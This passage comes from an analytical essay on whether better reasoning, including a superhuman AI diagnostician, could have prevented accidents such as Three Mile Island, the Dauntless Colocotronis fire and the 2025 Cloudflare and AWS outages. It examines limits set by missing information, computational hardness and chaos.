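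From April 1978, Babcock & Wilcox had both an engineer's account of a real event and an outsider's analysis of why such events would be dangerous. Perrow does not report that anyone there connected the two. Neither document reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who worked for a different company, Metropolitan Edison.

### Perrow's reply about warnings

Perrow knew all this, since much of it comes from his 1981 article, and he still called the accident unforeseeable. He argued that warnings stand out only afterwards. American utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. He asked what operators would do with a steady stream of reports and instructions that they would have to remember for years, use rarely and recall instantly in an emergency. In his view, everyone at Babcock & Wilcox did what they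 were supposed to do with both documents, and the priority they gave them looks wrong only in retrospect. Karrasch's office was busy with new safety standards from the regulator, which were obviously urgent.

Perrow gives an example of how judgments change after an accident. Inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe, and shortly afterwards it released toxic gas. The inspectors returned, called the plant "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company.

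Perrow also complains that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident blame them without checking how many plants had the same conditions and no accident. At least eleven earlier failures of the relief valve had not led to an accident like Three Mile Island.

These arguments work well against some of the supposed warnings. The leaking valve, the misplaced tag and the pump awaiting repair were all ordinary faults, and Downer's argument from hindsight covers them. The arguments work much less well against the warnings from Kelley and Michelson, who identified the danger in writing before the accident, clearly enough to be understood without hindsight.

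Giving this memo low priority was reasonable if hundreds of other memos at Babcock & Wilcox had predicted, just as clearly, disasters that never happened. Perrow shows that the company was busy, but he doesn't say how many such memos there were. The 2,000 reports come to five or six a day, which a small office could have read, but the difficulty was deciding which ones mattered.

He has another reply, which I think is stronger than the one about volume. Even with a warning, operators cannot always tell what kind of leak is under way, so they may not know whether the warning's instructions apply. A member of the Commission pointed out that the crew had to decide about the pumps before they could know that cutting them back was wrong.

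But an instruction can allow for this uncertainty. Suppose cutting back the pumps during a leak does harm L, leaving them on when there is no leak does harm S, and the chance of a leak is p. Leaving them on is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when p is greater than S ÷ (S + L). If damage to the core is a hundred times as bad as going solid, operators should leave the pumps on when the chance of a leak is above about 1%.

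The figures are invented, and going solid is sometimes a serious danger. The instructions the experts issued after the accident favoured leaving the pumps on, but another plant soon found those instructions dangerous to follow. So a better warning would have needed more thought than the memo contained. Even so, it would probably have prevented this particular accident, since the crew only needed to leave the pumps alone.

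### Whether it was a normal accident

Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that the accident was preventable. He contrasts Perrow's view that some major accidents are inevitable for technological reasons with an approach that traces them to management, particularly to failures in passing on information. The two documents fit that approach closely.

Perrow could answer that organizations always misplace memos and misjudge priorities, so such a failure is as unavoidable as a sticking valve. He had already explained in 1981 why warnings often fail to pass between companies. Each plant was tightly coupled but the industry was not, and each organization had its own concerns and an interest in playing down danger. He thought that linking them all closely would overwhelm everyone with signals. He and Hopkins agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether ordinary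 organizational failure is a mistake that someone should have corrected or a permanent condition that designers have to allow for.

This answer would be easier to accept if Perrow had applied it consistently. He denied that Fukushima was a normal accident on the grounds that its owner had ignored warnings. Three Mile Island passes this test only if warnings to anyone other than the owner don't count. The clearest warnings went to the manufacturer and the regulator, and Metropolitan Edison never saw them.

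But the owner had some warnings of its own. Water had leaked into the control system for the polishers, the machines that clean the feedwater, at least twice before, and another such leak probably started the accident. A second emergency procedure required operators to close the block valve when the drain pipe reached 130°F, but they had been running the plant with the pipe well above that temperature. If they had followed the procedure, even a stuck relief valve could not have drained the reactor. Perrow would say that the leak was only a trigger, and that another would have come along. That is fair for the polishers, but the relief valve was central to the accident.

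In 2001 Perrow conceded that people at all levels of the company "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents", but he thought the more alarming possibility was that an accident was eventually inevitable even if they had. By his own account, nobody does anything seriously wrong in the purest system accident, so Three Mile Island was not one. He still used it as evidence that a better-run plant would eventually have an accident, but the accident can't confirm a prediction about a plant where nobody had left the pipe hot for weeks.

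Perrow's 1981 article has a category that might fit better, the calculated risk, in which someone knew of the danger and accepted it. His example is the fire that killed three astronauts on the launch pad, which people reportedly knew was possible. The article also separates normal accidents from unique ones, such as a building falling in a giant earthquake, and discrete ones, in which one thing fails and the system contains it. Perrow admitted that the calculated risk category was messy, "open to debate after the fact and hidden from view before it". Fukushima belongs there if its owner knowingly ignored the tsunami warnings. Babcock & Wilcox's handling of the memo is a borderline case, because some of its engineers understood the risk but the people who could have acted on it may not have understood it.

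The same problem affects Perrow's view that Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* were not system accidents because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. According to Diane Vaughan, people at NASA gradually came to see signs of danger as normal. Perrow describes the warnings before Three Mile Island in much the same way, saying that people fitted them into their usual routines. If routine excuses the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, it is hard to see why it doesn't at least partly excuse those at NASA. If it excuses neither, Three Mile Island should not count as a system accident either.

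Perrow's theory could survive losing Three Mile Island as an example. He lists several close calls at other nuclear plants, along with chemical, aircraft and shipping accidents that he thinks fit his definition, and the *Dauntless Colocotronis* is a much purer case than Three Mile Island. But he says none of the chemical, aircraft and shipping accidents was catastrophic. Without Three Mile Island, the claim that system accidents will eventually cause a catastrophe rests on extrapolation from smaller events.

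Perrow thought catastrophes are rare because they usually require a coincidence, whether the accident behind them is a system accident or an avoidable one. After Bhopal, where between 4,000 and 10,000 people died, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby was different. So we can't infer from the rarity of catastrophes which kind of accident to expect next.

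### What an AI would have needed

An AI would mainly have needed reasoning to diagnose the accident, because the existing sensors were sufficient. The coolant's pressure and temperature, the pressurizer level, the drain pipe's temperature and the water in the sump were all available by the tenth minute. The AI would have needed a direct feed of these readings, because the printer was running so late, and it would have had to cope with some bad instruments, such as a faulty level indicator on a waste tank. A sensor that showed the valve's true position would have made the diagnosis trivial and cost far less than a superhuman diagnostician.

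The AI would also have needed a sound physical model of boiling water. If it had learned only from the training simulations, it would have made the same assumption as the crew, that a high pressurizer level means plenty of water. Michelson had worked out on paper that this could be false, so an AI with such a model could have done the same.

It is harder to say how much authority an AI would have needed. People at the plant repeatedly disbelieved correct information. On the afternoon of the accident, hydrogen exploded in the containment building and caused a sharp pressure spike, which one operator said they "kind of wrote off" as a possible instrument fault. At least one person understood the spike at the time, but word did not spread. Staff did not pass on extreme temperature readings from the core because they did not believe them. One supervisor thought that morning that the core was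 badly damaged but told nobody else at the plant, and others took days to reach the same conclusion. An AI reporting that the valve was open would have contradicted both the indicator light and the crew's training. On the other hand, closing the block valve was easy, and on one of Frederick's accounts the crew eventually did it without any diagnosis.

A lack of reasoning was less of an obstacle to foreseeing the accident, since several people had already done the reasoning. An AI with access to the files at Babcock & Wilcox could have matched Kelley's memo with Michelson's analysis in the spring of 1978. It could also have calculated when leaving the pumps on would make the system go solid, the question that held up the memo. Someone with the power to set priorities would then have had to send a letter to the plants, as the company did soon after the accident.

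An AI that worked only for Metropolitan Edison would have had a harder task, because the company had neither document. It would have had to discover the danger from the reactor's design and the plant's own records. That might have been possible, since Michelson had found the danger by studying a reactor that his employer was only thinking of buying.

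## Limits on diagnosis and prediction that hold for any reasoner

When people say that nobody could have known about a danger, they may be describing a limit of information, computation or measurement. The instruments may have given the same readings with the fault as without it, the facts may have been available but in more combinations than anyone could check, or the process may have magnified small measurement errors until a forecast was worthless. Greater intelligence helps with some of these limits much more than others.

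### Readings that fit a healthy plant too

If a relief valve's only instrument is a light that goes out when the control system sends the command to close, the light will go out even when the valve sticks open. Any reasoner that sees only the light, from a tired operator to the most intelligent machine anyone could build, has the same evidence whether the valve has closed or stuck, so it has to reach the same conclusion in both cases. If it reports a stuck valve when the valve sticks open, it will also report one every time the valve closes normally.

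In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues turned this idea into a formal property called diagnosability, and Sampath et al. (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, outline the approach. They model a plant as a set of possible sequences of events. The instruments record some events and miss others, including the faults. Write P(s) for the record that a sequence s leaves behind, which is s without the events the instruments missed. The plant is diagnosable for a fault f if there is some number n for which the following holds:

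If a sequence ends in f and at least n more events follow, every possible sequence with the same record as the extended sequence also contains f.

Within a limited time after the fault, the plant's record must become one that no healthy plant could have produced. The valve with one light fails this test because the light stays off forever in either case.

Suppose engineers add a pressure gauge that gives one reading a minute. In a healthy plant, the pressure can fall for up to three minutes after a shutdown, while a stuck valve makes it keep falling. A fourth falling reading therefore rules out a healthy plant, which makes the fault diagnosable. If a healthy plant could also lose pressure for hours, engineers could not tell the two cases apart from the readings, even with a perfect gauge.

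The definition requires only that the fault show up eventually. If the damage takes three minutes, a fault that shows up after four is found too late, so some engineers use a stricter version that requires the fault to show up within a fixed number of recorded events.

Designers can test for diagnosability before they build anything. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations*, a 2016 conference paper, credits Jiang and colleagues with an efficient test called the twin plant method. The method runs two copies of the model side by side, one with the fault and one without, and keeps only the pairs of runs that leave the same record. If such a pair can go on forever, the plant is not diagnosable. The test's running time grows as a fixed power of the number of states. But a model of 1,000 parts that can each be working or broken has 2^1,000 states, so in practice engineers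 have to test simplified models or one section of a plant at a time.

A reasoner that can act, for instance by closing a block valve to see whether the pressure recovers, can diagnose faults better than one that can only watch. The 1998 paper concerns a related idea, designing a plant's controller so that faults will be detectable.

Diagnosability also depends on the engineers' model of the plant. A plant can pass the test for every fault on their list and still have a fault that nobody listed, like the oil seeping past the shaft on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*.

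### How much a signal can tell anyone

Most real evidence makes a fault more or less likely without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount:

odds of a fault after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal with the fault ÷ chance of the signal without it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It depends on the plant and the instrument, so thinking harder about the signal doesn't change it.

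Suppose a valve sticks on 1% of the occasions when it should close, so the odds that it is stuck are 1 to 99. The light that shows only the command is equally likely to go out whether or not the valve is stuck, so the chance of a stuck valve stays at 1%. A different signal that is 20 times as likely when the valve is stuck as when it is not raises the odds to 20 to 99, or a chance of about 17%. A second independent signal of the same strength raises them to 400 to 99, or about 80%. If the second signal comes from the same sensor as the first, it adds little or nothing, and the chance stays near 17%.

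After one signal, a perfect reasoner would report a 17% chance of a fault, because the evidence supports no higher figure. If it declared a fault after every such signal, it would be wrong about five times in six. Superhuman diagnosis can at most close the gap between what the evidence supports and what people conclude from the same evidence. That gap was wide at Three Mile Island, but in other accidents it may be close to zero.

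A machine should also have an advantage when there are many weak signals. A reading that is only 1.2 times as likely when there is a fault as when there isn't is weak evidence on its own, but 20 such readings together raise the chance of a fault from 1% to about 28%, and 40 raise it to about 94%. No crew could do this calculation in its head while alarms were sounding. But it again assumes that the signals are independent, and it requires knowing the ratios. For a fault that has never happened, there are no past cases to estimate the ratios from, so the reasoner has to work them out from a physical model. If the model is wrong, as engineers' beliefs about fatigue were before the Aloha accident, the ratios will be wrong too.

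### Counting the combinations

The number of ways to choose k parts out of n is n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!). For a plant with 1,000 parts, the table shows how many sets of k parts could fail together and how long a computer would take to go through them at a million sets a second.

| Parts failing together | Possible sets | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | Half a second |
| 3 | About 166 million | Under 3 minutes |
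| 4 | About 41 billion | 11½ hours |
| 5 | About 8 trillion | 95 days |
| 6 | About 1.4 quadrillion | 43 years |

Three Mile Island involved four failures by Perrow's count. A computer that lists a million sets per second could list every set of four among a thousand parts overnight, but a real search would take much longer. If each part could fail in three ways and the order mattered, there would be about 80 trillion cases, and the computer would have to simulate the plant for each one, which takes far longer than listing it. Downer writes of systems with millions of interacting parts, and just listing the sets of three among a million parts would take more than 5,000 years at the same speed.

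Engineers rarely check combinations of failures one by one. An analyst building a fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the conditions that would produce it. Suppose an accident requires six barriers to fail, and each barrier can fail in ten ways. There are a million ways to pick one cause for each barrier, but the tree contains only sixty causes. If the causes are independent and each has a 1% chance, each barrier has roughly a 10% chance of failing, and all six fail together about one time in a million. The analyst gets this answer by adding the chances within each barrier and multiplying across barriers, without examining the million combinations.

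The shortcut works because the barriers have separate causes. If one power supply serves all six and fails 1% of the time, the chance of the accident is at least 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. Perrow lists this kind of common-mode connection among the features of complex systems. An analyst can get an exact answer by considering each pattern of shared failures in turn, but twenty shared causes have about a million patterns and fifty have about a quadrillion. Other methods are usually far faster, but no known method is fast for every possible tree. The calculation therefore stays easy in plants that Perrow called linear but tends to become difficult in those he called complex.

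Model checking also avoids listing cases. The engineer describes the plant as a formula with variables such as "valve 12 is open in minute 3", then uses a program to check whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula and puts the plant in a dangerous state. Such an assignment describes a complete accident sequence. If the program proves that none exists, the plant as modelled can't reach that state within the period the formula covers.

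This question is very hard in the worst case. It is an NP-complete problem, one for which people can check a proposed answer quickly but know no fast way to find one. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists, although nobody has proved it. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, concludes that such problems limit any solver, however clever. He writes on an investment firm's blog and is arguing against fears of superintelligent AI, but the theory supports him on this point.

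Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that this limit matters much less than it seems, because it concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. The essay cites a planning program that solved a formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds of search, and proved that another, with over a million variables, had no solution. The second result is more relevant to accident prevention, since safety requires showing that no dangerous sequence exists. Approximate answers can also be very good. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

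I think Branwen's argument is the stronger of the two for industrial plants, because the hardest cases tend to be ones that somebody made hard on purpose. Cryptographers do this, which is why Adams can point to codes that an AI probably couldn't break. Nobody designs a refinery to be difficult to analyse, and most of its parts affect only a few others. Greater intelligence also helps directly, since a better analyst can find the structure that makes a particular plant's formula manageable, but it does not help with connections missing from the formula.

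### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Some processes obey exact laws and still can't be forecast for long. *Chaotic Neutrality*, a book chapter, gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity. A difference of one part in a trillion in their starting positions eventually leads to entirely different orbits.

In a chaotic process, a small initial error δ grows roughly as δ × e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, Δ. Solving for that moment gives the prediction horizon:

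T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the forecast, no matter how long it was before.

Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces. A measurement a thousand times finer would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

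How much this matters depends on 1/λ, the Lyapunov time. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, says this time is typically less than a second for chaos in neurons and probably at least 100,000 years for the rock flowing in the Earth's mantle. The same thousandfold improvement would add less than seven seconds to a forecast of the neurons and at least 690,000 years to a forecast of the mantle.

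For the weather, even the logarithmic gain may be too optimistic. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) reports that errors in forecasting large low-pressure systems double about every three days. By the formula, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or a month. But errors in single clouds double faster, errors in the small eddies inside them double faster still, and both spread upwards to larger scales.

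Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, illustrates the effect with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose observations are perfect and forecasts are accurate for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes adds three and a half days, because errors at the smaller scale grow twice as fast. Halving them again adds one and three quarter days. With further halvings, the total approaches 14 days but never passes it, and after ten halvings it is within ten minutes of that limit. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave like this, and the question is related to a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If they do, no amount of measurement or computing will extend the forecast beyond the limit.

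AI weather models are subject to this limit too, and may not even represent it. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig compared the AI model Pangu with physics-based models after dividing the usual starting error by 1,000. The remaining errors grew rapidly in the physics-based models, as the theory predicts, but not in Pangu. Palmer's explanation is that Pangu could not learn how such small errors behave because its training data never contained them. A diagnostic AI trained only on a plant's normal records could have a similar blind spot.

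Forecasters work within the limit by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and seeing how far the results spread. Relief agencies now send supplies before a storm when the share of forecasts showing extreme weather passes a threshold they chose in advance. This lets them act on how likely a disaster is without knowing what the weather will be.

### Does unpredictability limit a superintelligence?

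Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on some abilities. They imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power but must obey the laws of physics, so it could not measure anything perfectly and could not predict a chaotic system for long. They accept that it might predict the statistics of the motion better than people do. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even the averages cannot be forecast.

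*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that if chaos stopped a superintelligence from planning, it would stop people too, yet people plan successfully all the time. The essay argues that what matters is whether humans have already found most of the regularities in the world, and that there is no good reason to assume they have. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that superintelligence would be weak, but it does not refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that particular predictions are impossible.

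The more useful objection is that people can often control what they can't predict. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it, which avoids the chaotic part of the board. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter takes this as a refutation, because a good player's score depends on control and hardly at all on predicting the twelfth bounce. The commenter's best example is the tokamak, a nuclear fusion device that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnets. The gas is highly chaotic and would escape in milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple controllers correct small disturbances before they grow. The commenter argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another.

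But AI Impacts says that controlling a chaotic system requires acting faster than the Lyapunov time, and on the same kind of quantity that the chaos amplifies. A tokamak's designers built in magnets that can do this. An operator who can only open and close large valves over several minutes cannot, however intelligent they are.

Branwen adds that small advantages accumulate. By their ratings, a leading chess program of 2016 would have been expected to score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and so to win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Accidents can work in a similar way. If a crew has five chances to notice a fault and notices it half the time at each, it misses all five about 3% of the time. A diagnostician that notices three times out of four would miss all five only 0.1% of the time. These figures assume the chances are independent, but at Three Mile Island one false belief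 about the valve undermined nearly all of them. Much of the benefit of a better diagnostician would come from making the chances less dependent on one another.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argues, by contrast, that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. A diagnostician in a plant is handicapped in a similar way by how far the damage has gone and how little the instruments show when it starts work, and a large enough handicap would defeat it however intelligent it is.

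The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term ones, where people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are also hard to find, and that a chief executive may need other qualities, such as charisma. It expects extra intelligence to bring smaller gains over long periods, but still some. If that's right, an AI's advantage should be larger in diagnosing an accident over minutes or hours than in foreseeing one over the decades of a plant's life.

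Branwen and Heninger disagree less about accidents than their titles suggest. One of Branwen's ways around a hard problem is to change the problem, as when a warehouse owner marks the floor so that robots don't need good eyesight. In a plant, this would mean the kind of redesign that Perrow recommended. Heninger's pinball players also change the problem when they steer the ball away from the chaos.

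### Which limits operate in industrial accidents

The cases described so far can be sorted by what people lacked at the time.

| Case | What was missing | Would better reasoning alone have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, the open valve | A correct inference from the readings | Yes |
| Mars Polar Lander | A comparison of two known facts | Yes |
| Petrochemical reformer | Knowledge of where the surplus fuel went | Perhaps, with some experiments |
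| Snorre A | A direct sign of gas under the seabed | Partly, from several vague signs |
| Aloha Flight 243 | Tests of corroded joints, and a reliable way to find tiny cracks | No, but it could have suggested the tests |
| *Dauntless Colocotronis* | Any reading of the leak, and knowledge of its route | Probably not |

Sorting the accidents involves some judgment, and the writers who described them picked them to illustrate their theories, so the proportions mean little. Still, most of the rows describe accidents in which information was missing, either because no instrument measured the relevant thing or because nobody had learned how some part of the system behaved.

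The amount of computation required is not the obstacle in any of these cases, but it would matter more in proving that a whole plant has no dangerous combinations left.

Chaos is not the main obstacle in any of the cases either. Boiling water and leaking gas are both turbulent, but diagnosis usually depends on totals, which are far more predictable than details. If a tank holds 60,000 gallons and loses 400 gallons a minute more than the pumps supply, it will be empty in 150 minutes however violently the water boils. An error of 1% in the rate of loss shifts that estimate by a minute and a half, and the error doesn't double every few seconds. Heninger and Johnson agree that averages of this sort can stay predictable.

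Chaos matters more for when an accident happens and how bad it is. Forecasters can predict the wind a few hours ahead well enough to guide an evacuation from a toxic release, but they can't predict it a month ahead well enough to schedule risky maintenance around it.

AI Impacts thinks chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable for any observer. If so, an AI could not have known weeks beforehand that a maintenance worker would leave two feedwater valves closed at Three Mile Island, though it could still have noticed afterwards that they were closed.

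## Whether a correct diagnosis is enough to stop an accident

Better diagnosis prevents an accident only if diagnosis was the step that took too long. People who respond to a failure have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. They stop the accident if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time until irreversible damage

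Superhuman diagnosis shortens one of the four steps in responding to an accident. Suppose the damage becomes irreversible after 60 minutes, and a crew needs 5 minutes to detect the problem, 40 to diagnose it, 5 to decide what to do and 20 to act. The crew needs 70 minutes and fails. With an instant diagnosis, it needs 30 and succeeds. But if acting takes 55 minutes instead of 20, the crew needs 65 minutes even with an instant diagnosis. A faster diagnosis therefore changes the outcome only when the other three steps fit within the deadline but all four together do not. Three Mile Island was such a case, because closing one valve would have stopped the leak.

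In Perrow's account of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, the captain took a short cut through the Scilly Islands to catch a high tide, and fishing boats kept him from making his last turn where he wanted. Six minutes later he took another bearing, realized that he had overshot the channel and ordered the helmsman to turn hard left. The ship did not turn because the captain had left the steering on automatic. He switched it to manual and helped to turn the wheel, but it was too late, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Once he had the bearing, he understood the ship's position and chose a response almost immediately, but he had lost six minutes before taking it and then lost more time because of the steering.

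### What tight coupling does to each term

*Normal Accidents* lists six tendencies of tightly coupled systems. Most of them affect the time available or the time needed to act.

| Tendency | Effect on the time condition |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Damage comes sooner |
| Steps have a fixed order | Acting takes longer, because the crew cannot skip or rearrange steps |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Acting may be impossible if that method has failed |
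| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Damage comes sooner, and acting takes longer |
| Buffers and backups exist only if designers included them | The crew cannot improvise more time or another remedy |
| Few substitutes | Acting takes longer if a part or a specialist is missing |

Interactive complexity makes a fault harder to diagnose, but none of these tendencies do. A perfect diagnostician would therefore remove much of the effect of complexity but leave the coupling unchanged. A nuclear plant with one might come to resemble a dam, still tightly coupled but no longer hard to understand.

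But diagnosis can affect the deadline indirectly. A correct diagnosis can stop operators from making an accident worse, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency water. It can also help them decide faster, because people hesitate less when they are sure of the cause.

### The *Dauntless Colocotronis*

The tanker was carrying 48,741 long tons of crude oil when it struck the sunken barge at about 5 a.m. on 22 July 1977. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation(s) M-78-45 through -52* (1978), oil reached the engine room and ignited within minutes.

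Perrow mentions only a slight jar, but the crew had a little more evidence. *Nunley v. M/V DAUNTLESS COLOCOTRONIS* (Livaudais, 1987), the federal court judgment on the accident, recounts testimony from the bridge and the engine room. The pilot noticed the ship swing to port but did not take this as a sign that it had hit anything. Below, the second assistant engineer felt a bump and saw the engine slow briefly. Someone who had all three observations might have suspected a collision, but could not have learned from them that the hole lay beside the pump room or that oil was leaking past a shaft. A crew member would have had to go and look, with only minutes to do so.

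Even if the crew had known everything from the moment of impact, they could not have closed the hole, which divers did not finish patching until about the end of the month. They could have left the engine room and shut its doors. They might have stopped the engines to remove some sources of sparks, although Perrow says an engine room always has a spark somewhere, and a loaded tanker drifting without power in a river is also dangerous. After the impact, probably no one could have prevented the first explosion.

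The National Transportation Safety Board believed that proper use of a fire hose might have put out the fire before it did extensive damage. Perrow reports that the crew sprayed water in a way that spread the oil, perhaps because they didn't realize that oil was burning, in which case a correct diagnosis would have helped. The Board also concluded that shutting the engine room doors would have kept the fire out of the living quarters. That required no diagnosis, but someone had tied a door open, and the crew had not held a fire drill for three and a half months. Firefighters from outside then lost time because they had no plan of the ship. All 35 people on board escaped, but the fire burned until 6:07 p.m., thirteen hours after the collision, and the ship was not worth repairing.

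People had far longer to deal with the wreck itself. The Army Corps of Engineers found it by sonar in January 1974, the day after the barge sank, and asked the Coast Guard to mark it. Two buoys disappeared, and the Coast Guard gave up marking the wreck in February, citing high water and the cost. The barge's owner hired a specialist to search the river with a magnetometer, which detects metal. He mistook an object elsewhere for the missing barge and apparently mistook the real one for an ordinary river barge.

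According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation(s) M-78-53 through -55* (1978), a companion letter, the Corps could not find the wreck again in July 1974, or in August 1977, after the accident. A magnetometer survey located it that September, exactly where the first report had put it. A correct identification in 1974 would have left three and a half years to act, but it might not have prevented the accident, because the Corps already considered the object a hazard, whatever it was, and had not removed it.

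### Cloudflare, November 2025

Large computer networks are useful for comparing the four terms because their operators sometimes publish minute-by-minute timelines of outages. The harm from an outage grows for as long as the service is down, with no single moment of irreversible damage, so the useful measure is how much an instant, perfect diagnosis would have shortened the outage.

Cloudflare is an American company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, many of them began showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Every five minutes, a program queried the database to build a file that helps Cloudflare recognize automated visitors. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries, and the enlarged file went out to every machine in the network. The software that read the file crashed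 because the file exceeded its limit of 200 entries.

Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because the database was receiving the change gradually, and the program produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on entirely separate equipment, also went down by coincidence, and there had recently been a series of very large attacks that flooded networks with traffic. A better diagnostician might have noticed that the network changed state on the same five-minute schedule as the file, and that the trouble began 23 minutes after a change to the database.

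Cloudflare gives two start times for the outage, 11:20 in its description and 11:28 in its timeline. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on external monitoring, puts the first failures at about 11:30, which fits the later time better. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers were confident of the trigger at 13:37, deployed a good file at 14:30 and had everything working at 17:06.

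Finding the cause took 2 hours 9 minutes, counting from 11:28. An instant diagnosis would have shortened the main service failure, which lasted 3 hours 2 minutes, by about 71%. If the clean-up had still taken as long, it would have shortened the whole incident, which lasted 5 hours 38 minutes, by about 38%.

Both figures could be too low. Engineers stopped the bad file 47 minutes after identifying the trigger, and they may have spent some of that time checking the diagnosis. Once they had tested an older file, they needed only six minutes to deploy it everywhere. A shorter outage would also have left less to clean up. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customers' control panel from about 14:40 to 15:30.

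Engineers also reduced the harm half an hour before they knew the trigger. At 13:05, they switched two dependent services to an older version of the failing software, which coped better. A remedy that works for many causes can come before the diagnosis, so the four steps don't have to happen in order. Diagnosis also slowed the network further, because the tools that attach debugging information to errors used so much computing power.

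### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage that lasted 14 hours 32 minutes, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner draws up lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, publish them. Each Enactor checks that its list is newer than the published one, but only once, before it starts. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly while another published a much newer list and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that old list, leaving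 the directory with no address for the database. The automatic system could not repair this. AWS runs three Enactors so that the system can survive failures, but the accident came from an interaction between two of them, which is close to what Perrow meant by a system accident.

Engineers identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the start. They had restored the addresses by 2:25, and customers could connect again by 2:40. The repair took more than twice as long as the diagnosis, partly because the fault had disabled internal tools that the engineers needed and had to get working first.

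The database's recovery then set off another failure. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a record called a lease for each physical machine, and a management program has to check every machine every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the outage began. When the program tried to renew them, there were so many that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had "no established operational recovery procedure". After trying several remedies, engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines at 4:14, and they had restored all the leases by 5:28.

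Even then, a backlog of network settings delayed new servers until 10:36. Automatic health checks tested some of those servers before their settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and took working capacity out of service. Monitoring detected this at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. Some data warehouse customers did not get their systems back until 4:05 the following morning.

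An instant diagnosis of the DNS fault would have saved 50 minutes, which is 29% of the database outage but only about 6% of the whole incident. Knowing at 2:25 what was wrong with the leases and how to fix it would have saved up to another 1 hour 49 minutes, for a total of up to about 18% of the incident. The 18% figure is generous because it counts inventing a recovery procedure as diagnosis.

But these estimates assume that every later step would have taken just as long, and the collapse is a reason to doubt that. Leases were expiring slowly, and with an instant diagnosis the database would have returned at about 1:35, when fewer had expired. If the program could have renewed them before its attempts timed out, the collapse and most of the next twelve hours of disruption would have been avoided. In the best case, the outage would have ended after about two hours, a reduction of 86%. AWS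 doesn't say how many leases had expired at any given time, so outsiders can't tell where between 6% and 86% the true reduction lies.

Someone who had foreseen the rush could also have limited it before restoring the database. Foreseeing it would have required predicting the effects of the repair, a different task from finding the fault. Engineers can rehearse such a recovery, and AWS says it is now building tests that do so.

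### Cloudflare, February 2026

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a failure that engineers found fairly quickly but took hours to undo. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet in blocks called prefixes. A new clean-up task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion. The request left a value blank, so the server treated it as a request for every block, and the task began deleting them all. The task was part of a programme to make the network more resilient by replacing risky manual work.

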